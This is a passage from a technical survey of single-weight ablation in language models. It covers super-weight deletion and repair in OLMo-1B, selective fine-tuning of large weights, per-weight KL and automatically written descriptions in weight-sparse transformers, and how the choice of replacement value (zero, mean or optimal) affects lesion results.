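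A rule can also be more reliable for high-scoring weights than for low-scoring ones. Sun and colleagues tested SNIP, a pruning method closely related to ranking by the absolute value of wg, on Llama-7B. Removing half the weights in one step gave a perplexity of 231.48, far worse than 17.29 with magnitude or 7.26 with Wanda. Value times gradient was poor at selecting weights to discard, although in Datta and colleagues' experiment it found weights that were harmful to remove and that magnitude missed. A low score shows only that the loss is nearly flat around the weight's trained value. If the flat region ends before zero, as it may for a super weight, the weight can be essential despite a very low score.

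Newer pruning methods combine the signals. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradient information to Wanda's score. *Model-Dowser* (2026) multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input and by a measure of how strongly the model's final output responds to changes in the value that the weight feeds. *Model-Dowser* uses this product to rank weights and does not claim that it predicts the exact effect of changing one.

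Wanda's score should be high for a super weight, because both the weight and its input are unusually large. Using the score to search a whole model would mean comparing it across outputs and layers, which the pruning method avoids. Like a spike search, it could also pick out weights that are dispensable. For example, a weight that produces the massive activations in Gemma-2-9B could score very high, but Owen and colleagues removed those activations with little harm.

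## OLMo-1B: repairing a model without restoring the deleted weight

Zero ablation keeps every other weight fixed, so it cannot show whether a small change to those weights would make up for the missing one. The LessWrong post *superweight damage repair in olmo 1b utilizing a single row* tests this by deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a correction to the matrix row that had contained it, with the rest of the model frozen. One person ran the experiment on a laptop without a GPU.

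The deleted weight is at [1764, 1710] in layer 1's down-projection, one of two positions that Yu and colleagues list for this model. The author compared three versions on a sample of WikiText-2:

| Version of OLMo-1B | Cross-entropy (nats) | Perplexity | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.86 | 17.4 | 0 |
| One weight deleted | 7.97 | 2,884.3 | 5.03 |
| Row repaired | 3.23 | 25.2 | 0.37 |

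Deleting the weight raised the loss by 5.11 nats, close to the KL of 5.03, so the predictions became much worse as well as different.

The repair removed 4.74 of the 5.11 nats, or 93%, and reduced KL by the same proportion. The remaining 0.37 nats leave perplexity 45% above the original, so the 99.7% recovery measured in raw perplexity overstates the repair. For comparison, Llama-2-13B lost 0.33 nats when Sun and colleagues zeroed the smallest half of its weights.

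### Training one row to copy the original model

The correction is a list of 8,192 numbers, one for each weight in row 1764. If Δₖ is the k-th number, the repaired row is

W′₁₇₆₄,ₖ = W₁₇₆₄,ₖ + Δₖ

where W is the matrix after the deletion, so its entry at column 1710 is zero. This row calculates only output 1764, the one that the deleted weight fed. At token i, the correction therefore adds Σₖ ΔₖXᵢₖ to that output and leaves the layer's other 2,047 outputs alone. It trains about one in every 156,000 of the model's weights.

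The author trained the correction by distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities. The original and damaged models processed the same text, and each training step adjusted the correction to reduce the KL divergence between their predictions. The loss did not use the actual next token in the text, so the training rewarded the damaged model for matching the original rather than for learning more about Wikipedia.

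Training ran for 400 steps with two passages each, so the correction was trained on at most 800 passages, all from the first 2% of WikiText-2's training split. This was enough to change the model's answers. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model repeatedly wrote that Tokyo was in the ocean, while the repaired model answered Japan.

The result comes from one training run on one weight in one model, and an individual published it without peer review. The training and test text both came from Wikipedia, so the recovery might be smaller on computer code or conversation. The author has published the experiment's code, and rerunning it on other text would take little computation.

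### What the correction learned

The author expected training to put the missing value back at column 1710 and concluded that it had not, for three reasons:

- The cosine similarity between the correction and the original row was only about 0.13, so the two were nearly perpendicular.
- The correction's norm was about 3.01, against 1.14 for the original row.
- Performance fell significantly when the author kept only the correction's top 16 entries.

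The correction's norm is too large for it to contain only the missing weight. A correction containing only that weight would have a norm equal to the weight's absolute value, which cannot exceed the original row's norm of 1.14.

The low cosine is weaker evidence, because a correction could restore the weight exactly and still have a cosine of 0.13. Suppose the deleted weight was 0.67, which is plausible because the largest weights in OLMo-1B reach 0.83. If the correction restored it and also added entries unrelated to the rest of the row, giving the correction a total norm of 3.01, the cosine would be 0.67² / (3.01 × 1.14), or 0.13. A cosine of 0.13 is also not especially low for lists this long, since two randomly oriented lists of 8,192 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.01.

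Keeping only 16 entries tests the idea better. A restored weight of 0.67 would probably be among the largest entries, and keeping it should have preserved much of the repair. The drop in performance suggests that the correction relied on other entries, although the author gives no figure for it. If the top 16 were the largest by absolute value, this was also a form of magnitude ranking, which ignores the inputs. In that case, a different set of 16 might have worked better.

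The procedure did not prevent training from restoring the deleted weight at column 1710. The correction's value at that column would show how much of the weight came back. Holding that entry at zero and retraining the rest of the row would be better still.

The author describes the repair as a new, distributed circuit. But every entry in the correction feeds output 1764, so the repaired model may simply produce the same super activation from different inputs. Suppose the deleted weight was 0.5 and multiplied an input of 400, contributing 200 to the output. Another input of 100 at the same token would need a weight of 2 to contribute the same amount. Replacing a large input with smaller ones requires larger weights, which could explain why the correction's norm is so high.

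One obvious substitute for the deleted weight is the model's other published super weight, at [1764, 8041]. It is in the same row, so training could have enlarged it to replace some of the deleted weight's contribution to output 1764. Comparing that output token by token in the original, damaged and repaired models would show whether the repair restored the original activation or improved the predictions in some other way.

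The spread over many entries may also come from the training method. The Adam optimizer, a common choice, moves all weights by roughly similar amounts, even when some gradients are much larger than others. If the author used it, the repair could have spread across the row even if a few entries would have been enough.

### The "marine biology" reading

The author also noticed a marine theme among the tokens where the damaged model's predictions had changed most, which included "American lobster", "North Sea", "European species", "crab" and "molluscs". The damaged model had also put Tokyo in the ocean and repeated "mar" many times. The author tentatively suggests that the weight supports a marine or coastal feature and that the correction rebuilt it.

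A simpler explanation may be that the test text included an article about a marine animal. The documentation for the software library GluonNLP shows that WikiText-2's validation split begins with an article on the European lobster, *Homarus gammarus*. In *wikitext validation decontamination 8grams*, a filtered copy of WikiText's validation text, this article contains all of the author's five terms except "North Sea". The author does not say which split the test sample came from. If it came from the start of the validation split, marine words would be common among the worst-affected tokens whatever the weight did.

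The size of the damage is also evidence against the weight being specialised for marine topics. KL averaged 5.03 nats over the whole sample, so if the damage affected only one token in 20, KL at those tokens would have to average about 100 nats. The damaged model also failed on a prompt about the capital of Canada and ended up repeating "of", which is closer to the general shift towards stopwords that Apple describes after a super weight is removed.

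The lobster article cannot explain why the model repeated "mar" after a prompt about Tokyo, but one odd continuation from a broken model is weak evidence for a marine feature, and the idea is untested. An experimenter could test it on text about many subjects by checking whether predictions of marine words worsen more than predictions of equally rare words on other topics.

### Needing a weight and being unable to replace it

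Ablation gives strong evidence that the frozen OLMo-1B model depends on a super weight. It does not show that other weights could not perform the same function, or that the super weight is a good target for training.

The model recovered most of its performance after changes to a single row, which is evidence that the deleted weight can be replaced. The correction apparently did more than refill the empty position. The weight is still just as essential in the frozen model, whose other weights could not adjust, but the ablation does not show that some ability was stored in that one number and lost with it.

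Earlier work found similar recoveries after larger deletions, but with much more retraining. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes pruning the neurons that small language models relied on most to recognise names of people, places and organisations. DistilBERT's accuracy collapsed, but two passes through the training data restored most of it, and after eight passes it matched or exceeded the original. The concepts had moved to neurons in earlier layers.

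A model can also compensate for a deletion without any training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some of this self-repair to later components that normally oppose the deleted one. Deleting that component also removes their opposing effect, so part of the behaviour survives and the ablation understates the component's importance. Any such compensation in OLMo-1B happened during the run that produced the loss of 7.97 nats. The 5.11 nats of damage therefore remained after any self-repair, whereas the LessWrong repair required new values for the weights.

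Changing the optimizer, like changing the normalization, can prevent a model from developing extreme activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion weights, about the size of OLMo-1B, that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens without the usual activation outliers. They replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid favouring particular positions. It is still an open question why the massive activation in an ordinary model develops at one position rather than another.

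### Training only the super weights

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, the study whose pruning results cover ten models, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether the few weights that matter most to a model are also the best ones to adjust when teaching it a new task. They trained selected weights in OLMo-1B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions, froze the rest, and tested the model on 2,376 other questions.

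For comparison, they also used LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. This changes every weight in the matrix, but not independently.

| Weights trained | Trained numbers | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65 |
| "Super weight" positions | 100 | 25.30 |
| "Super weight" positions | 4,096 | 26.30 |
| The 4,096 positions and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59 |
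| Random down-projection positions | 4,096 | 64.18 |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77 |

Training the selected positions reduced accuracy to chance, while training the same number of random positions did not. The team ran the random control with only one seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), so its 3.5-point gain over the untrained model is uncertain. In the same study, ordinary LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.88% in one experiment and averaged 62.90% over ten seeds in another. The 38-point difference between random and selected positions is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

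As in the pruning experiment, the team gives conflicting accounts of whether they chose the 4,096 positions by magnitude ranking or from the published coordinates. Either way, very few can be super weights in Yu and colleagues' sense, because only two coordinates have been published for OLMo-1B and the team's own spike search found only 58 positions across 1,000 texts. The experiment therefore mostly tests training large weights. Training just the two published weights would directly test whether super weights are good targets.

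Subramanian and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, which produces a large gradient and a large update. They also argue that changing isolated weights breaks their relationship with the rest of the layer. A simpler possibility is that the training steps were too large for these positions. Every training experiment used a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam moves a weight about as far whether its input is large or small, but the same move changes the output much more when the input is large. When the team trained the 4,096 positions and their neighbours, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, as it might if the steps were too large. Repeating the runs at several lower learning rates would test this.

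Individual weights changed by 8% on average and 31% at most. In Llama-7B, accuracy barely changed when Yu and colleagues altered the super weight by more than that. If OLMo-1B is similar, the collapse probably came from many large weights changing at once.

The LessWrong repair also casts doubt on the team's conclusion that successful training needs coordinated changes across a whole layer. Training 8,192 numbers in one row, including both super-weight positions, greatly improved the model. The team's largest direct training run also used 8,192 positions, but accuracy fell to about 25%. The comparison is loose, because the repair trained a damaged model to match the original's probabilities, while the team trained an intact model to answer exam questions. Still, the repair shows that training a super weight's position along with its row need not ruin a model.

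Other fine-tuning research distinguishes the weights a model depends on from those worth training. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) argues for updating the smallest weights, partly because this preserves more of what the model had already learned. *Super-Tuning* (2026) lists two earlier methods that also favour small weights.

*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It first replaces each weight matrix with a simpler approximation that filters out what it treats as noise, then trains the "principal weights", those that are largest in the approximation. The method is for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that training only the principal weights worked worst of the selections it compared. Freezing the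 principal and large weights and training the others, about 70% of the model, nearly matched training everything.

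## Weight-sparse transformers: measuring individual weights by KL divergence

Most weights in an ordinary language model have so little effect that removing one reveals almost nothing about its role. A weight-sparse transformer is an experimental model whose training forces most of its weights to zero. Each remaining weight has a larger effect, so an experimenter can ablate a typical one and see where in a text the predictions change.

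### Training with most weights at zero

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

This is magnitude ranking, but the team applied it throughout training, so the model could adapt to each deletion. A zeroed weight still receives a gradient and can return if a later update makes it large enough to survive the cut. According to the appendix of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training and avoided leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights. They also gave the model a dense table of which tokens tend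 to follow which, so that the sparse weights would not need to store this information.

Most of these models have a residual stream of 2,048 values. A neuron in a dense model of that width takes input from all of them, while a neuron in a sparse model takes input from only a few, which makes its inputs much easier to examine. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a neuron in one of the sparse models that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Ablating each weight separately suggested that some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

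Gao and colleagues also looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that perform particular tasks, and found that those in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. One circuit, which closes a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark, has nine connections. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability.

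Finding a circuit requires removing most of the model at once, which can give misleading results. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the search on models trained on simple stories. The search found small circuits for real tasks, but also for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 parts and was more than 95% accurate, although the original model had no reason to learn the task. Removing so many parts had let the remaining ones work in a new way. Single-weight ablation largely avoids this problem because it leaves the rest of the trained model unchanged.

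### KL at each position

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study, published in July 2026, covers two sparse and two dense models:

| Model | Weights at zero | Test text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | about 99% | CodeParrot, a collection of Python code |
| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | SimpleStories |
| Drori's dense model | no constraint | SimpleStories |
| Pythia-70m | no constraint | The Pile, a large mixed collection |

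Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so they give the fairest comparison. Pythia-70m differs from the sparse models in several other ways.

The Python text that Gao and colleagues used for training is not public, so CodeParrot is a substitute. The model's cross-entropy is 2.34 nats on CodeParrot, 3.70 on SimpleStories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, so CodeParrot is much closer to the training text than the other two. It may still differ from the training text in ways that matter for some weights.

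The researchers sampled nonzero weights uniformly at random from each model's feed-forward layers. For each weight, they ran the model with and without it on the same text and calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at every position. These values show where the predictions changed as well as how much, while an average over the whole text would show only how much.

Zeroing a weight has no direct effect at tokens where its input is zero. Gao and colleagues' models keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point and set the rest to zero, so a given weight does nothing at many tokens. Attention can still carry the effect of zeroing a weight from one token to later ones.

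For each weight, the researchers took the positions that together accounted for 90% of the total KL and showed them to another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, with up to eight tokens of context on either side. Gemini wrote 100 candidate descriptions of what the positions had in common, each as a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), Marin-Llobet is quoted as saying that the project aims to write a function that correctly predicts when a weight matters.

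The description of one weight in the Python model is simply that the current token is "import" or "from". Most of the other descriptions also refer to particular tokens, and some include a condition on a neighbouring token.

### Restoring the weight only where a description applies

A description may sound right and still miss most of a weight's effect. To test each one, the researchers zeroed the weight everywhere, then restored it only at the positions where the description applied. If f is the description, the test uses four losses:

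- CE₀ is the loss of the unmodified model.
- CE_∅ is the loss with the weight zeroed everywhere, so Delta CE = CE_∅ − CE₀.
- CE_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f applies.
- CE_¬f is the loss with the weight restored only where f does not apply.

From these they calculated two scores:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / Delta CE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / Delta CE

A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, because restoring the weight should help where the description applies and make little difference elsewhere. Here is an invented example:

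| Version of the model | Cross-entropy (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.000 | |
| Weight zeroed everywhere | 2.010 | Delta CE = 0.010 |
| Restored where the description applies | 2.002 | recovery = 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8 |
| Restored everywhere else | 2.009 | inverse = 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1 |

The overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. In this example, they are 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. The researchers call a weight interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the positions in the text.

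The inverse does not protect against descriptions that are too broad, although the paper's introduction presents it as doing so. A description that applies to every token gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Only the limit of half the positions excludes such a description, as the paper acknowledges when it introduces that limit.

The inverse also adds little information. If a weight's effects at different positions were additive, recovery and inverse would sum to 1 and the overall score would equal recovery. The sums in the published examples are close to 1. One weight has a recovery of 0.34 and an inverse of 0.65, and another has 0.27 and 0.73.

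The limit of half the positions is also generous. A description that picks half of the positions at random should score about 0.5, and one that picks half can pass if those positions contain three-quarters of the effect. That is better than chance, but it gives only a vague idea of when the weight matters.

Recovery can also exceed 1. The researchers attribute this to measurement error in weights with a very small Delta CE, but it can also happen when a weight helps in some places and hurts in others. One weight in Drori's sparse model has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. If the effects are additive, the weight's benefit where the description applies is 122% of its net effect, and its harm elsewhere offsets the extra 22%.

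Conditional restoration could also show at which tokens the super weight in Llama-7B matters, which Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment left unclear. An experimenter could restore the weight only at the first token, then also at full stops and line breaks, and calculate the recovery at each stage.

Per-position KL alone would not show where a weight acts, because it measures where predictions change. A super weight may act at the first token and alter predictions throughout the text. Gemini would then receive affected positions of every kind and might never output "first token" as the description.

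### From a thousandth of a nat to the noise floor

In all four models, the absolute value of Delta CE ranges from above 10⁻³ nats to below 10⁻⁶. It exceeds 10⁻⁴ for many weights in the sparse models, but for few in the dense models and none in the Pythia-70m sample.

These effects are all small compared with the 5.36 nats that Llama-7B lost without its super weight. The study describes typical weights, so it does not show whether any of the four models has an essential weight.

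The published distribution also uses absolute values, so it does not distinguish increases in loss from decreases. A weight with an effect of 10⁻³ could be among the most useful in the sample or among the most harmful.

Removing a single weight should have a larger effect in a sparse model because performance depends on fewer weights. The Transformer Circuits Thread study of virtual weights allows a rough estimate. Its model predicted text 4.94 nats better than uniform guessing, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats for each of its 331 million virtual weights. Dividing 5 nats among 50,000 weights would give 10⁻⁴ nats per weight. The effects of removing weights separately do not add up to the total, but the calculation indicates the rough scale.

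Even in a sparse model, many nonzero weights have no measurable effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, but 66 of them had effects below the noise floor, the level at which measurement error is as large as the effect.

That is some evidence against a claim in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity ensures there are no interference weights, which are useless or harmful connections. The 66 weights appear to do almost nothing on the stories the model was trained to predict, though they may still matter on other text.

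### Why small effects need more text

The study's noise floor is about 10⁻⁶ nats, perhaps partly because of rounding. The Python model's loss on CodeParrot is 2.34, and 32-bit floating-point numbers near that value are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a difference of 10⁻⁶ is only about four steps. If rounding is the limit, an experimenter could lower the noise floor by computing the change in loss at each token and summing the changes in 64-bit format.

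The choice of text is another source of error, because a weight's average effect depends on which tokens happen to be in the sample. Running the original and ablated models on the same text removes much of the variation, because difficult passages raise both losses. The remaining uncertainty in the average is

standard error = s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the change in loss from token to token and N is the number of tokens, treated as independent. Suppose s is 0.01 nats. For the 95% margin of error, about two standard errors, to be no larger than an effect of 10⁻⁴, the experimenter needs 40,000 tokens. For an effect of 10⁻⁶, the same calculation gives 400 million. Weights with smaller effects usually vary less from token to token, which reduces the amount needed, but neighbouring tokens are not really independent, which increases it.

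The Transformer Circuits Thread researchers used a billion tokens to estimate the effect of each sampled virtual weight on the loss. With that much text, even a negligible effect can be statistically distinguishable from zero, so they also chose a range around zero in which they considered effects too small to matter. They classified a weight as helpful or harmful only if its whole 95% confidence interval was outside that range, and as practically zero only if the whole interval was inside it. They classified all other weights as uncertain.

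This distinction matters for conditional restoration because recovery and inverse both divide by Delta CE. If Delta CE is 10⁻², an error of 10⁻⁶ in CE_f changes recovery by 0.0001. If Delta CE is 10⁻⁶, the same error changes recovery by 1, so a description that fails completely can get a perfect score for a weight that does nothing.

Choosing the best of 100 descriptions makes lucky scores more likely. To correct for this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided each model's text into 12 separate slices. They wrote and chose the descriptions using one slice, tested them once on a second, and then again on each of the other ten. The ten scores give an average and an error bar.

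### How many weights have a reliable description

The strictest measure, which the researchers call the robust rate, counts a weight only if its description averages at least 0.75 on the ten held-out slices and the error bar makes a lucky result unlikely. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed each test, with its standard error:

| Model | Same text (%) | One held-out slice (%) | Robust rate (%) |
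|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 ± 3.9 | 35.3 ± 3.9 | 15.0 ± 1.7 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 ± 1.5 | 17.2 ± 1.4 | 9.6 ± 1.1 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 ± 1.4 | 9.0 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 0.6 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

Testing on more text removed nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models. The researchers also estimated that if they changed the text, around 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights would remain in the sparse models, but only 47% in Pythia-70m.

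According to the abstract, the gap between sparse and dense models widens once unreliable descriptions are discarded. For Drori's matched pair, only the ratio between the two models' rates grows. The sparse model's rate is 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text and 6.4 times on the robust measure, while the difference barely changes, from 8.2 to 8.1 percentage points.

Dense weights might also fail more often because their effects are smaller and harder to measure. The researchers report that sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the comparison is weak for the largest effects, where the dense models have few weights.

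If the standard errors are ordinary standard errors of a proportion, the samples contained between about 150 and 1,300 weights. The samples for Gao and colleagues' model would have contained about 150 weights in the first two columns and about 440 in the third. The figures of 35.3% and 15.0% may therefore come from different sets of weights, although chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

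The abstract also says that 12–31% of weights in the sparse models have a single short description, which matches none of the columns. The two sparse models scored 21.4% and 37.3% on the original text, 17.2% and 35.3% on one held-out slice, and 9.6% and 15.0% on the robust measure. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the work, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one held-out slice. The paper does not explain the 12–31% range, which may come from another draft or a different setting. The robust rates are better to cite because they depend least on a lucky sample.

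The paper's conclusion gives a much higher figure, that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. This figure counts the zero weights as explained because they do nothing. If 99% of a model's weights were zero, the claim would be true even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

The rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-4o changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, and more weights counted as interpretable when a stronger model wrote the descriptions. The four tested models ranked in the same order whichever model wrote them, so the evidence that sparse weights are easier to describe is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

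### Effect, description and weight size

A weight can have a real but small effect, and even a large effect may be hard to describe. The weight that matters at "import" and "from" has an almost perfect description, with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, but its effect on the loss is only 0.00042 nats, which changes perplexity by about 0.04%. The weight is clearly not essential to the model's overall performance, although it may matter for those two words.

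Weights with larger effects were more often interpretable, but most still failed the test. Among weights in the sparse models with effects of at least 10⁻⁴ nats, roughly a quarter had a robust description. (The paper later says that "most" of the weights in this range are interpretable, which contradicts its own figure.)

A failed test may also reflect the limits of the descriptions. One weight in the Python model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the description could also use the preceding eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Other weights may depend on the meaning of a passage, which a short Python function cannot easily detect. Even a successful description shows only where a weight matters, without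 explaining what it computes there.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do not compare the effects with the absolute values of the weights, so their study does not test magnitude ranking directly. Training selected the nonzero weights largely by size, yet their effects differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Being large enough to be kept therefore does not guarantee a large effect, but the largest of the kept weights could still tend to have the largest effects. The researchers could check this by plotting the effects they measured against the weights' stored values.

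The virtual weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread study show how weak the relationship can be. Among those leading directly from the token "IN" to the output, the median weight is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effect on the predictions is 10,000 times smaller than the greatest. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to the output, the researchers estimate the effect as

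½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the input and p is the probability of the token that the weight makes more or less likely. The effect grows with the square of the weight, so a threefold difference in size would account for only a ninefold difference in effect. The input strength s is the same for all the weights from "IN". Most of the remaining difference must come from p, because changing the score of a token that the model already considers almost impossible barely changes its predictions.

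## Lesioned language models: the choice of replacement value and output measure

Zeroing part of a model can harm its performance either because the model loses something it needed or because later layers receive a value unlike any they received in training. Researchers sometimes call deliberate damage to a model lesioning, after the study of brain injuries. Some have tested how much their results depend on using zero rather than another replacement value, and on how they measure the damage.

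### Missing information and misleading values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the text that later layers use. Spoofing inserts a misleading value, which can make later layers treat the text as a different one or can create a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

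Spoofing is a serious problem for activations because many of them are normally far from zero. Suppose an activation stays between 49 and 51 whatever the text. It carries little information, and replacing it with its average of 50 changes it by at most 1. Replacing it with zero changes it by about 50, so zero ablation could make it look important. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) expresses the difference by splitting an attention head's output into two parts:

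output = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a set of reference texts, and δ(x) is the part that varies with the text x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

Whether a unit's activation is replaced with zero or with its mean, μ, hardly matters when μ is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods in seven models, applying each to the units most involved in grammatical agreement. In five of the models, mean activations were tiny, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where mean activations are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

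Massive activations are the extreme case because they are huge but hardly vary with the text. When Sun et al. set them to zero, perplexity became infinite in one model and rose to 5,729 on WikiText in another.

The choice of replacement value also matters more when an experimenter removes most of a model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes keeping only the components that seemed responsible for a prediction and replacing all the others. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% when it was a value taken from another text. When only the chosen components were replaced, the results varied by just seven percentage points across replacement values.

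Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results, even for important components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K word problems reduced performance by 40.6%, while mean ablation reduced it by 36.3%. The difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

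### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose replacing an activation with whichever constant does the least damage. If A is the activation and M_A(X, a) is the model's prediction for text X with A set to a, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss of M_A(X, a) measured against M(X)

where M(X) is the unmodified model's prediction. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the activation's average and improve it by gradient descent. The same constant replaces the activation for every text, so it cannot carry information about any particular one. Zero and the average are constants too, which means that neither can do less damage than a*.

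Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute all of the extra damage from zero and mean ablation to spoofing, because both remove the same information about the text as optimal ablation.

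That reading is reasonable for a component that carries information, but less convincing for one that supplies a constant. If a massive activation hardly changes from text to text, optimal ablation would do almost no damage, since a* could be the activation's usual value. Zeroing it can still destroy the model's performance. Optimal ablation measures how much a model relies on variation in an activation, so a small effect does not mean that the weights producing the activation can be safely deleted.

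Optimal ablation also cannot be applied directly to a weight. A weight is already a constant, and its current value is the one that best preserves the original predictions, so the method would leave every weight unchanged and measure no damage.

### Replacing weights with averages

Zero is an ordinary value for most weights, because training usually starts from random weights centred on zero and weight decay pulls them back towards it. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) checked whether their results depended on using zero as the replacement value.

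Their main experiments covered five versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, each with about a billion weights. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights, chosen at random, in one attention or feed-forward matrix at a time. They then checked the models' output for symptoms of aphasia, the language impairment that can follow a stroke.

The control used only Gemma-3-1B-IT. The team removed 75% or 100% of the weights in four kinds of matrix at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. They then repeated each lesion, replacing each removed weight with the average of the whole matrix, of its row or of its column.

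| Replacement | Size compared with the removed weights | Median difference in KL from zeroing (log₁₀ units) | The same difference as a factor | Average change in text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 0.2% | 0.008 | 1.02 | 1.37 |
| Row mean | 2.5% | 0.070 | 1.17 | 2.46 |
| Column mean | 4.9% | 0.190 | 1.55 | 2.70 |

Replacing weights with the global mean gave almost the same KL as replacing them with zero because the mean was close to zero. The generated text still changed, with an average shift of 1.37, slightly larger than the 1.16 that separated lesions of the attention key matrix from feed-forward lesions on the same scale. The models always generated their most probable token, so a tiny difference in probability could change one word and then everything after it.

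Replacing weights with row or column means had larger effects, even though these means were also small, probably because identical weights do not cancel out. For example, if an output has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and its weights are 0.03 in size with random signs, the products largely cancel and the sum is typically about 0.95 in magnitude. Replacing every weight with 0.001 gives a sum of 1.0, which is about as large even though the weights are thirty times smaller.

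This build-up cannot happen when an experimenter replaces a single weight. Suppose a row of 8,192 weights contains an outlier of 0.8 and the others average zero. The row mean is about 0.0001, so replacing the outlier with the mean would remove 99.99% of its value. Mean replacement of a single outlier weight is therefore nearly equivalent to zero ablation.

Zeroing an outlier weight may still cause spoofing, because zero can be a normal value for the weight and yet produce a very abnormal activation. Removing Llama-7B's super weight makes its super activation much smaller, so later layers receive a first-token representation unlike any in training. Some of the damage could come from that mismatch. The weight is essential either way, but the cause of the damage matters for explaining what the weight does.

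An experimenter could zero a weight and add its average contribution back to the output. If the model recovered, the weight would be essential as the source of a constant. The experimenter would have to average first tokens separately, since a contribution of 200 at one token in a thousand averages only 0.2 over the whole text. When Owen and colleagues replaced massive activations with averages, they likewise calculated one set for starting tokens and another for the rest.

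Roll and colleagues' control provides little evidence about super weights. They never removed a weight by itself, and most known super weights are in earlier layers than the ones they tested. They found that damaging one matrix in a single layer of a seven-billion-weight model caused no detectable symptoms, which would be surprising if they had zeroed a down-projection containing a super weight like Llama-7B's.

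### Adding noise instead of writing zeros

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, preferred random noise to zeros. They damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and asked it to name pictures from a test given to stroke patients. The noise changed each selected weight w to

w′ = w(1 + ε)

where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They then looked for settings that reproduced the mix of errors made by each patient.

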